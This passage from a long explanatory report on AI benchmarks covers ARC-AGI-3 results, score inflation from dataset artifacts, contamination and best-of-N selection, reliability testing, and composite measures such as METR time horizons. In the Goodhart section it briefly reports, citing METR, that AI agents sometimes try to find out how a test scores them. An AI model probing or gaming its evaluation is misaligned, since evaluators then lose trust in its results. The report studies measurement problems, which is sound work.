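Chollet's line will probably be hard to maintain, because ideas move across it. The foundation expected this, noting that chain-of-thought prompting began as an outside technique before OpenAI built it into o1. Alexis Fox, who helped make the Duke harness, and her colleagues won first place in the 2026 paper competition for PRO-LONG, which gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search the record with code. Nothing in that description is specific to ARC games. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) cites a score of 97.4% for PRO-LONG with Claude Fable 5, counting the better of two runs and allowing 2,000 actions.

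The same paper explains why code makes a good memory. If an agent writes "the red block moves two cells" in prose, no error appears when the block later moves three. If it writes the rule as a short program, it can run the program against every move so far and find where the rule fails. This helps with any task that has a record to check against, including most software work.

### Whether near-perfect scores show AGI

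ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Someone arguing that AGI has arrived can point out that Astra did this for dozens of skills. The games were private and differed from the published ones, and no language model could have learned their rules from the web. Astra still learned them in fewer moves than the typical person who finished them. These are strong results on a test designed to expose what AI lacked.

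They also count against a judgment the foundation published five months earlier, which was either wrong or out of date by September. In its April paper, the foundation wrote that reasoning models work well only where they have a lot of knowledge about a field and an exact way to check answers, and that even the latest models showed limited ability to cover new domains. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to offer neither the knowledge nor the checks.

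The foundation could defend it by arguing that companies may have trained on look-alikes. Companies had five months to generate imitation games, as they may have done with puzzles, and outsiders cannot inspect their training data. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it, but the only defense it described that works without a company's cooperation is keeping the private games different from the public ones. A new set of games in a different format, used before anyone has had time to prepare, would provide better evidence.

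Action efficiency doesn't include the cost of computation. Astra's 99.9% run with the adapter cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $20 a game at most. A measure that included cost would still put people well ahead, though AI prices have tended to fall fast, as they did on ARC-AGI-1.

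The games also cover only a small part of what people can learn. They last minutes, wait for the player and have a single way to win. "Any skill a human can" includes making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which no robot had done when Astra scored 100%. Chollet says that solving ARC is a necessary step toward AGI but is not AGI itself, The Decoder reported after AI models beat ARC-AGI-1. By the usual logic of a practical test, the results from March to July ruled out every model then available, but a pass only removes one reason for saying that a model falls short.

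Tufa scored 72.56% with a system built for these games and run on one graphics processor, about as well as a leading general-purpose model did with the standard harness. As with ARC-AGI-1, a high score therefore does not show whether a system is specialized or general-purpose.

### ARC-AGI-4

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The benchmark will concern what the organizers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. Faisal reports that the organizers think the results of 2026 showed that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. Their examples include OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. They think the same abilities, which include finding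 goals, planning, remembering and exploring, explain the scores on ARC-AGI-3.

Many mathematicians would say that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require new ideas, so the foundation will have to define invention more precisely. It will also have to find tasks that ordinary people do well, which is harder for invention than it was for colored grids.

Each ARC benchmark has lasted a shorter time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, from 2019 to 2024. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 after about 16 months, and GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 in a little over five months. The foundation does not regard this as a failure, because the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people. That gap moves as AI improves, so each benchmark has to be replaced. When Chollet announced o3's score, he said AGI will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that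 are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

This standard replaces the search for a final test with a search for gaps, and failing to find any is evidence only if people have looked hard. If a small foundation with one style of puzzle runs out of ideas, there may still be gaps in housework, long projects or conversation that it never examined. The standard also depends on comparison with ordinary people, so if most people fail ARC-AGI-4 too, a low AI score on it will not reveal a gap of the kind Chollet described.

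## How benchmark scores rise without a matching rise in ability, 2018 to 2026

ARC Prize has replaced its benchmark twice, partly because it suspects that companies trained their models on imitations of its puzzles. Most other benchmarks stay in use for years with their questions and answers on the web. Their scores can rise because models have improved, but also because the questions contain accidental clues, the answers have leaked into the training data, or a company tried many versions of a model and published the one that scored highest by chance.

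The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. People usually quote a later wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that achievement tests can be good indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but not when the scores become the goal of teaching.

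According to ARC Prize, companies now use ARC-AGI scores to promote new models and raise money. This gives them a reason to look for shortcuts, but scores can also rise faster than ability without anyone intending it.

### Clues in the questions

In a natural language inference benchmark, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true, might be true or cannot be true, given the first. Researchers built SNLI, a large benchmark of this kind, in 2015 by showing crowd workers photo captions and asking for one new sentence of each type. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. A worker wrote that at least three people were on the dock (true), that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family (possibly true), and that she was not taking money for them (false).

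Without the caption, nobody should do much better than guess. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* with a simple program that only counts words and pairs of words. Trained and tested on only the second sentence of each pair, the program chose the right label for 67% of SNLI's test questions and about 53% of those in MultiNLI, a similar benchmark with more varied texts. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34% to 35%.

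The program had learned the crowd workers' habits. The quickest way to write a false sentence is to add "not" or "nobody", or to say that someone is sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Many captions were about dogs, so workers often wrote false sentences about cats. To write a sentence that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose, which made it longer. Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, which gave a sample caption about two dogs running through a field and a sample true sentence saying that there were animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the best clues that a sentence was true.

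Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions into easy ones, which the word-counting program had answered correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three leading systems scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded, correctly, that researchers had overestimated how well such systems could reason about sentences. But 72.7% is still a good score, because the obvious clues in the hard questions point to wrong answers, and a system that relied on them as the word-counting program did would have scored close to zero.

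Researchers call this shortcut learning. The makers of the scripted coffee robot planned its shortcut, but nobody planned this one. Training rewards whatever pattern predicts the answer, and the workers had accidentally supplied an easy one. The SQuAD programs misled by a single distracting sentence had learned a similar shortcut.

Deleting the questions that contain clues does not work well. If researchers delete every false sentence containing "no", the word becomes a sign that a sentence is true or possibly true. Deletion also removes valid questions, such as those that rely on the fact that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the clue words across the three labels, or having a program warn workers when they repeat a common trick. *HypoNLI* (2020) points out that such precautions make data collection slower and more expensive.

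Having language models write the sentences is cheaper, but their writing also has recurring patterns. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the one-sentence experiment on pairs written by language models and again found that the second sentence often revealed the answer. Programs trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' writing shares some of these patterns.

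Another approach corrects for the clues in training instead of changing the data, by giving less weight to examples that a program can get right from one sentence alone. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that this raised accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points. But SNLI's test questions contain the same clues, so a system that stops using them may gain little or even lose points. Eight years after the first study, the words that best predicted a false sentence still included "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

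### A fresh copy of a mathematics test

A test with no clues in its wording can still overstate ability if models have seen the answers. GSM8k, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, all on the web. By June 2024 the top models scored over 95% on it. To find out how much of this came from contamination, Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote a new test in the same style, GSM1k, and kept it private (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

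A lower score on the copy of GSM8k could simply reflect harder problems, so most of the work went into matching the difficulty of the two tests. People wrote 2,108 problems without help from any language model. Reviewers checked them, other people solved them without seeing the answers, and the team discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the writer's. Because models make more mistakes with big numbers, the team then dropped more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, which left 1,205 problems.

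Three checks suggested that the copy was a good match for GSM8k. People shown four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from the copy. Two language models too old to have been trained on GSM8k scored about the same on both.

Some newer models did worse on the new problems, including nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families. The largest drop was 8 percentage points. On 1,205 problems, a model that gets 80% right has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 1.2 percentage points, so chance could explain a drop of one point but not a drop of eight.

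The best models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, had almost no drop in score. Their makers may have filtered the test out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to do the arithmetic whether or not they had seen the problems. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

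Even models with inflated scores had real ability. Phi-2's score dropped by 6% on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model with over 25 times as many parameters.

Memorization was only part of the explanation. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was a modest 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the text a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models had almost no drop even though their training data included a few GSM8k problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also inflate a score indirectly, by training on similar problems or by choosing the version of a model that does best on the benchmark.

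A private test set prevents much of this, but only for a while. Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k problems to companies' servers, as ARC Prize does with its semi-private puzzles. They held back some extra problems in case the others leaked, and promised to publish everything by June 2025 at the latest. A private set also takes a lot of work to build, since nearly half the problems people wrote for GSM1k were left out of the test.

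Outsiders cannot inspect secret questions, so they have to trust whoever keeps them. ARC Prize, which recognizes only scores on its hidden tasks, has recruited academics, including Melanie Mitchell, to audit its testing. Five AI labs donate to ARC Prize, which says the donations do not affect their scores. A cheaper alternative to keeping questions secret is to turn each problem into a template and change the numbers every time. The supply of new questions is then endless, but they cover only a tiny part of what a problem writer could ask.

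### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a real bug or missing feature, along with the code from before it was fixed, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests then check the result. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark, with three engineers on each task, and removed those that seemed unfair. It became a standard measure of coding ability.

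In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

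Many of the tests rejected correct work. In one task the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests also check for fixes to two others.

The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of these would score about 84%, so a much higher score would depend on lucky guesses or on having seen the answers. OpenAI found evidence that its GPT-5.2 had seen answers. The model solved 31 tasks that the engineers considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it referred to a parameter that the task description did not require but that the project had added in a later release. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

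To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task, in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores.

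Bad tests lower scores, while contamination raises them. The two faults also interact, because a model trained on the original fix can supply a function name that the tests require but the task description doesn't mention.

The research group Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark. Epoch had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contained errors, well below the 16% that OpenAI's audit implies. When Epoch runs the test, it cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history, which contains the human fix. This stops a model from looking up the answer but doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Epoch also improved its harness in February 2026, and the unchanged models it retested scored significantly higher.

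OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination and did not get any model to reproduce a complete fix. But its public tasks are also on the web, so contamination may grow with time. OpenAI also favors tasks that experts write in private and trained reviewers grade, which avoids both faults but takes far more work.

### Publishing the best of 27

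Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that began in 2023, has no fixed questions and so no answer key to leak. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings. A lead of 100 points means the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of about two million of these contests and found that a few companies could test unannounced versions of a model on Arena and then publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March. The study found no private versions from academic labs. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on Arena.

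The advantage does not require any version to be better than the others. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model. Each copy's rating is its true strength plus some luck, because different visitors vote on it. Singh and colleagues' ratings had margins of about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points.

A single copy has a 2.28% chance of landing at least two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

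1 − 0.9772²⁷ ≈ 46%.

Averaged over all outcomes, the best of the 27 lands 2.0 standard errors too high, or about 22 points.

| Identical copies tested | Average error of the best rating, in standard errors | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 28 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to Arena. One was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The paper's simulations are less reliable, because they show a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

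When a company chooses its best-scoring version, the published rating is too high on average, because that version was probably also lucky. The company could argue that its versions are not identical and that choosing the best one is ordinary product development. This is partly true, since users get a better model if one version really is better. Singh and colleagues also note that nothing guarantees that customers can use the version on the leaderboard.

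They recommend that Arena publish every rating and allow each company perhaps three private versions at a time. By the table above, a limit of three would cut the error from 22 points to 9. Another remedy is to discard the votes used to choose a version and rate that version again with new ones, which removes the luck but takes more of the volunteers' time. None of these rules can stop a company from using its own paid testers to choose between versions, though that would not exploit luck in Arena's votes.

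Companies also receive the requests that Arena visitors send to their models, and can train on them. OpenAI and Google each got about a fifth of this data. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on training sets of the same size but with different shares of Arena data. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks Arena's ratings, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training set. The extra data did little for other tasks, so a model could about double its win rate on ArenaHard without becoming much more useful elsewhere.

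### Right once or right every time

A score also depends on how attempts are counted. If a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly and its attempts are independent, it scores about 50% with one attempt, 94% if one success in four is enough, and 6% if all four must be right. A company can accurately report 94%, but that figure applies only to users who can recognize the right answer among four.

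Most benchmarks allow one attempt or reward the best of several, so they miss occasional mistakes on easy tasks. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that models able to solve graduate-level problems still failed elementary ones, and suggested judging models by how rarely they fail, as engineers judge web services.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, 2026).

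The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the variations, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Repeating the questions would not have lowered the score if the models had always missed the same few, so they must have made scattered errors on questions they could usually answer. The five models scored 100% when one success among several attempts was enough.

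Humanity's First Exam also makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions. Its designers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Choosing questions this way exaggerates how often models fail, which is the reverse of the Arena effect. The results are a good way to compare models, but the 85.8% is not an estimate of how often a model will handle a simple request correctly.

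Showing that a model is highly reliable takes many test runs. To be 95% sure that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tries, a tester needs about 3,000 correct answers in a row. For less than once in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) developed a method that cut the number of runs by up to 156 times on arithmetic problems with changeable numbers. They found that models with nearly the same benchmark accuracy could differ substantially in how often they failed. The method would be much harder to apply to a robot that makes coffee, because arithmetic problems are easier to vary and mark.

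### When an imperfect score still tracks progress

The pressure that Goodhart described usually comes from people. But AI agents now sometimes try to find out how a test scores them, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Examiners can keep the scoring program out of the agents' reach and read the records of what the agents did, but these records are often too long for people to read in full.

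Benchmark scores can be too high and still track real improvement, so Goodhart's law does not make them worthless. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a famous image-recognition benchmark. Every program scored lower on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the programs kept nearly the same order, and the better ones led by more than they had on the old test. Similarly, the models with the highest scores on GSM8k mostly kept them on GSM1k, a set of unpublished problems.

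Score inflation matters more when the difference being measured is small. If a benchmark can inflate scores by up to eight points, a rise from 20% to 80% still includes at least 52 points of real improvement, but a rise from 80% to 86% may include none. SWE-bench Verified went through both stages. OpenAI says it gave a strong signal of progress after its release, and stopped doing so only when the best models were close to the highest score that its sound tasks allowed. Competing companies' models are often just a few points apart, so a benchmark that gives good evidence of the field's progress over three years can still be poor evidence of which company is ahead this month.

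## Measuring by many tasks and by paid work, 2007 to 2026

A shortcut that works on one benchmark adds little to the score on a test that combines a hundred tasks. Russell Wallace suggested such compound tests in 2011, and many researchers now use them to measure partial progress. They no longer have to guess which task captures the core of intelligence, but they have to decide how much each task counts.

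### A formula that includes every task

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took this idea as far as it can go and included every task that a computer could set. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

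- π (pi) is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
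- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the results for all the environments that a program can describe.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. When an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents, on average, for choosing the simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments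 but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One weakness of that appeal is that the situations an agent actually faces may not have short descriptions.

Narrow systems score badly on this measure. Suppose the shortest program that describes chess is 1,000 bits long. Then perfect chess adds at most 2^(−1000), which is less than 10⁻³⁰⁰, to Deep Blue's total. Legg and Hutter show that Deep Blue would score lower than a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because that program can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

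The same weights also give complex environments too little influence. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. Describing a stranger's kitchen would surely take far more than 100 bits, so making coffee there would barely affect the score. Legg and Hutter did not know how well people would score, but they suggested that human brains might be too specialized for processing sights and sounds to score very highly.

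Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and the formula, like Chollet's, depends on shortest programs, which no general procedure can find. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of these run forever and there is no general way to tell which. A practical test therefore has to use a sample of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) presents a prototype that tests agents in randomly generated environments.

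José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, an earlier relative of the formula, avoids the problem because its measure of complexity also counts a program's running time, which makes the measure computable. Each question asks for the next letter in a sequence. For example, the sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. People have taken the C-Test with plausible results, but Legg and Hutter criticized it for testing only prediction, not action.

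### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter's formula needs a reference machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to a program's length, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a long text, but in the formula ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

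Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the language used to describe environments. They imagined an environment in which one choice of first move brings the maximum reward forever and any other brings nothing. They then constructed a language in which this environment is very short to describe, while every ordinary environment takes, say, ten bits more than before. More than 99.9% of the total weight then falls on that first move. If AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, does not make the winning move, it scores below 0.001. In another language, an agent that does nothing can score almost the maximum.

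Leike and Hutter call these languages unnatural, and Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple languages would make little difference to highly capable agents. But there is no agreed definition of a natural language. The physicist Markus Müller tried to define one by rating languages on how easily they could simulate one another, but the attempt failed because the ratings never settle on fixed values. Choosing a language therefore still amounts to choosing the weights, which the formula had seemed to make unnecessary.

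### How weights decide the winner

For example, system A might score 90 on one task and 20 on another, while system B scores 50 on both.

| Weight on task 1 | Weight on task 2 | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 69 | 50 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 55 | 50 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 41 | 50 | B |

A is ahead whenever the first task has more than three-sevenths of the weight, or about 43%. The right weight can't be worked out from the scores. If the first task is writing software and the second is looking after a child, an employer and a parent will reasonably weight them differently. Equal weighting is also a choice, and under it, splitting one task into two gives that work a larger share of the total.

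GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on each of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. But GPT-5's distance from AGI does depend on the weights. Its score would be 100% if only reading and writing counted, and zero if only storing new memories counted. A test with many tasks can therefore show that one system is better than another without showing how far either is from AGI.

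### Scales based on human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues base their scale on the assumptions that general intelligence has the same parts in a machine as in an educated adult, and that psychologists' tests for people can find them. The scale is a list of task descriptions with examples. People apply it by hand using the best tests available, so anyone can produce an estimate, and two graders may disagree.

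The scale's designers did not want systems to pass by compensating for a missing ability with workarounds they call "capability contortions". For example, a model that misremembers facts can look them up on the web, and one that cannot store new memories can reread everything relevant each time it starts work. Rereading may be enough for an afternoon of programming, but it becomes expensive and unreliable when a job builds up weeks of material.

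Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the framework a major improvement on narrow rankings but objects to its equal weights, which let a system earn points for speed even if it cannot learn anything from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues gave a similar warning about their total score and recommend publishing all ten scores along with it.

Programmers had gamed tests of this kind long before. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that scored near the human average on several IQ tests. Legg and Hutter explained in 2007 that IQ tests don't work on such a program because they assume the test taker is not a collection of algorithms written for common IQ questions. This is always true of people but may not be true of a computer. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions and trying similar new ones, which would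 catch a program with memorized answers but might not catch one that had practiced every type of question.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also start from human psychology, but they don't combine the results into a single total. They propose testing an AI system and a group of people on the same broad set of tasks for each of their ten faculties, under the same conditions, and reporting the share of people the system beats on each faculty. The tasks should be private, independently checked and varied in format. The people should be a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

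This gives the scale a meaningful unit, since "better than 70% of adults at reasoning" is easier to interpret than 7 points out of 10. But there is still a weighting problem within each faculty, because somebody has to combine scores on many different tasks. The paper mentions several ways to do this but doesn't choose one.

The standard is also strict. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real situations. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰) would meet this standard. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is larger, but most people would still fail it. A system could therefore fail it while being as capable overall as many working adults.

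Private tasks make it harder to prepare for the test, though a company could still train its system on similar tasks or add tools to it. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, and admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The more immediate obstacle in March 2026 was the lack of good tests for many of the abilities on the list, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

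### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR's scale needs no list of mental abilities because it sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a "50% time horizon" of 4 hours and 50 minutes, meaning that METR expects the model to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert that long. It does not mean that the model worked for nearly five hours.

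METR combined three benchmarks to cover a wide range of difficulty. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that one has 66 small software steps that take people one to 30 seconds, while another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. A model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

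Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the following figures.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year. A later update put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*.

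The scale assumes that the time a task takes a person is a good measure of its difficulty for a machine, which is false for some tasks. Multiplying a thousand pairs of ten-digit numbers by hand would take a person days, but a pocket calculator does it easily. That does not mean the calculator has a time horizon of several days. The measure works only for tasks where human time and machine difficulty rise together, as they have so far in METR's software tasks.

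A 50% success rate is also a low standard. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability at all. How much a model's time horizon shrinks at a higher standard depends on how steeply success falls with task length on METR's curve. If the odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long, a model with a 12-hour horizon has even odds at 12 hours, 2 to 1 at six, and 4 to 1, or 80%, at three. It reaches 95% only on tasks of about 38 minutes or less. For someone who needs work done correctly without checking it, the 38-minute figure is more relevant than the 12-hour one.

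Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further and argues that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark, partly because METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. This is a good reason to doubt the horizon lengths, but a weaker reason to doubt their growth rate. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical experts, every horizon in the table would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error differed between short tasks and long ones.

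Witkin's other objection is to the tasks, and the evidence for it is in METR's own paper. The tasks have answers that a program can check, involve no other people, seldom require the model to make good use of a limited resource, and seldom include a penalty for mistakes. Real work often differs on all four points. Lee adds that people in workplaces may have to work out what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did it well.

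Training heavily on short, checkable programming tasks would raise a model's horizon without necessarily making it better at other work. AI companies have a strong incentive to do this. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's horizons and that Wall Street investors study the chart.

The benchmark is also running out of hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the longest tasks, so METR could say only that its horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos at about 16 hours, and some commentators thought the model had broken the graph. Marcus replied that there was still plenty of room at 80% or 95% success.

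### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tests AI agents on 240 real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, game development, video and product design. A typical project cost $200, and the average one took a professional about 29 hours. The AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did. The projects don't have checkable answers, so people compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's.

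In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, which would be 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects the standard error is around three points, so luck cannot explain the 20-point gap.

These results are hard to dismiss as puzzle solving, because clients wanted the work done. The idea behind the index is close to Nils Nilsson's goal of automating most paid work. It measures the value of work and does not define intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately kept economic value out of their own definition because a narrow technology can be worth a great deal without being intelligent, as the iPhone, which has earned billions, shows.

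The index counts every project equally, which is again a choice of weights. If nine projects were worth $100 each and one were worth $5,000, an agent that completed only the nine small ones would have automated 90% of the projects but only about 15% of their total value. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that requires talking with the client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take months to judge. So 41.3% is not the share of freelance work that AI can do, and it is even further from the share of all jobs it can do.

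A company could raise its score by buying thousands of similar projects from freelancers and training on them. It could also give its agent specialist programs for drawing floor plans, editing sound and building 3D models. A client who wants a floor plan would not care how the agent made it, but this collection of programs would be no better a sign of general ability than the collections that Goertzel and his readers discussed in 2011.

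### Predicting text

Researchers can also measure language models without using tasks. Before a company trains a model to follow instructions, it trains the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text and code. The model's pretraining loss measures its prediction error on text it has not seen. A model with a lower loss also compresses that text better.

A sender and a receiver who have the same prediction program can use shorter codes for more likely words. If the program gives "sat" a probability of one half after "the cat" and "slept" a probability of one quarter, "sat" takes one bit and "slept" takes two. In general, a word with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. The loss is the average number of bits per word over the whole text, apart from a change of units. Better predictions therefore make the file smaller, and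 the receiver can recover every word by running the same program.

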